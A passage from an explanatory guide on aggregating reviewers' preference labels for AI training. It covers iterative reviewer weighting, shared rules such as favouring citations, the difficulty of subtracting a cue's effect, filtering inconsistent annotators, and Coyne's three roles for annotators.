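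3. Score the reviewers again using these probabilities. On answer 1, Gita and Hugo now get 0.64 of a point each and the others get 0.36.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

| Round | Accuracy of Gita and Hugo | Accuracy of Ines, Jon and Kim | Chance that answer 1 is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 75% | 64% |
| 2 | 95% | 67% | 98% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |

The method overruled the majority on answer 1 because Gita and Hugo agree with the group more often on the other answers. This is sensible if people make mistakes independently, since two careless people would rarely agree on everything. But the method assumes independence and can't test for it here, and eight answers are far too few to justify such certainty.

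The assumption fails when reviewers share a rule. Suppose three people on another team accept every answer with a citation and reject every answer without one, while two others check the claims and are always right.

| Answer | Citation | Really | Three who go by citations | Two who check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Yes | Right | Accept | Accept |
| 4 and 5 | Yes | Wrong | Accept | Reject |
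| 6 and 7 | No | Wrong | Reject | Reject |
| 8 | No | Right | Reject | Accept |

The majority verdicts follow the citation rule, so the three people who use it start with a score of 100%, while the two checkers start with five out of eight, or 63%. A perfect score gives a verdict infinite odds, so further rounds change nothing. The method ends up assigning a probability of 100% to the wrong verdict on three answers, and it gives the best reviewers the same score as Ines, Jon and Kim. More answers of the same kind wouldn't correct the error, and more reviewers with the same rule would strengthen it.

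If an expert checks the three answers on which the groups disagree and the team enters those verdicts in the calculation as known answers, the checkers score 100% and the others 63%. The team should still check some answers on which everyone agrees, because a rule shared by all five people would cause no disagreement.

### Subtracting the effect of a cue

If a developer suspects that its reviewers favour citations, it could try to estimate β, the amount that citations add to an answer's score, and subtract it. But β can't be estimated from comparisons alone. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, point out that adding some amount to the quality of every answer with a cue such as citations, and subtracting the same amount from β, leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Any value of β therefore fits the data equally well, as long as the quality estimates can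 change to match. They confirmed this in 48 sets of comparisons by AI judges, where even 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about β.

Statistical software will still give a figure, but it depends on an assumption, usually that quality and the cue are unrelated. When that was true, correcting for padded wording helped Xu and colleagues find the best answers with several AI judges. But in a set of real summaries, where people rated longer ones higher, correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries that the researchers found from 52% to 43%.

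*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzed votes from a French site where the public compares chatbots. It found that models that used more formatting had higher ratings, and that adjusting for formatting lowered those ratings. The votes weren't enough to determine whether the adjustment had removed a bias or part of what made the answers good.

The experiments on reviewers' rules avoid this problem by varying only the cue. When reviewers compare two versions of the same answer, quality cancels out, so if they choose the version with a citation 73% of the time, β is 1. An irrelevant citation makes the best test because a careful reader has no reason to reward it.

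A developer can also test the correction on comparisons with trusted answers and use it only if it improves the results. With ten or more trusted comparisons, Xu and colleagues never adopted a harmful correction in their tests, but even with 40 comparisons, they missed about 40% of the cases where correcting would have helped. All this work used AI judges, so the figures may differ for human reviewers.

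Corrections can also go too far, move the problem elsewhere or leave little signal in the labels. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that after developers tried to remove a preference for long answers from their reward models, some of the models preferred short wrong answers to correct ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting a single bias can redirect training towards another. *Style over Substance* (2026) found almost no signal in people's preferences between descriptions of emotions after removing the effect of style.

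### Removing inconsistent reviewers

Removing unreliable people from the data is simpler than modelling their rules, but it can change the standard as well as reduce the noise. The finding by Ghafouri and colleagues that removing inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. For each person and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated:

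inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme ÷ variance expected in random groups of that person's ratings

The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so keeping only their ratings makes the labels stricter. The paper's appendix simulates five-person votes. Compared with drawing voters from all annotators, drawing them only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% may therefore include both sets of changes.

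It isn't clear that the stricter labels are better. A low inconsistency score can come from a settled view or from a crude rule. Someone who gives every prompt about self-harm a 90 has an inconsistency score of zero, while someone who reads more carefully and rates a question about warning signs differently from a request for methods has a higher one. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a person can consistently apply an unusual interpretation, such as taking "helpful" to mean "informative", and that nobody has shown whether this filtering improves reward models.

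They also found no separate group of bad annotators. Inconsistency varied smoothly from person to person, and age, education and politics hardly predicted it, so any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. A developer could give inconsistent people's labels less weight instead of deleting them. It could also remove people who fail on items with known answers, which is a much better reason than disagreement with colleagues. In the citation example, dismissing the lowest scorers would remove the only two people who check claims.

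### When a personal standard is an error

Only some questions have known answers. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers should first decide which of three roles they want annotators to play: extending the developer's judgment to more cases, providing evidence, or exercising authority on behalf of the public. Evidence can be about facts or about what a community thinks, and this difference affects how a developer should treat an annotator's personal standard.

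| Purpose of the label | Example | Is a personal standard an error? | Should the developer remove people who disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgment | Should the chatbot sound formal? | Yes, if it departs from what the developer wants | Yes, if they often depart from it |
| Evidence about facts | Is this drug dosage correct? | Yes, if it leads to wrong answers | Only if they lack expertise or are often wrong |
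| Evidence about a community's views | Would people find this offensive? | No, if the annotator is there as a member of the community | No, this would distort the sample |
| Authority | Should the chatbot take sides on a political controversy? | No, within reasonable limits | No, this would defeat the purpose |

OpenAI took the first approach for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. Its researchers wrote in 2022 that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they selected annotators partly for agreeing with them. In a project that same year, Anthropic's researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely as they saw fit. Coyne classes this as seeking evidence.

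Problems arise when a developer mixes these purposes. If it wants to know what the public finds offensive but removes annotators who disagree with its staff, it will mostly learn what its staff find offensive. A majority vote can also lose information the developer wanted. If 40% of people find a joke offensive, the majority label is "not offensive", whereas recording the percentage would preserve the disagreement. Coyne therefore recommends separate labels and procedures for qualities such as accuracy, style and offensiveness, although this costs more and doesn't settle how to weigh them against each other.

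Coyne's argument doesn't justify preserving every personal rule. Under it, annotators have authority only as members of a random or representative group, and only if the developer agrees to be bound by them. Few labelling projects meet those conditions. People can also be mistaken about what serves their own aims. Someone may prefer answers with citations simply because they like to read further, but if they prefer them because they think citations make an answer true, a developer can test that belief.

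The same label can come from either person, so the developer has to ask the reviewers. It could show them how often cited answers turned out to be right, then let them judge some of the pairs again. If they keep their choices, the developer has good reason to treat the rule as a preference. If they change their choices, the original labels were partly errors even by the reviewers' own standards.
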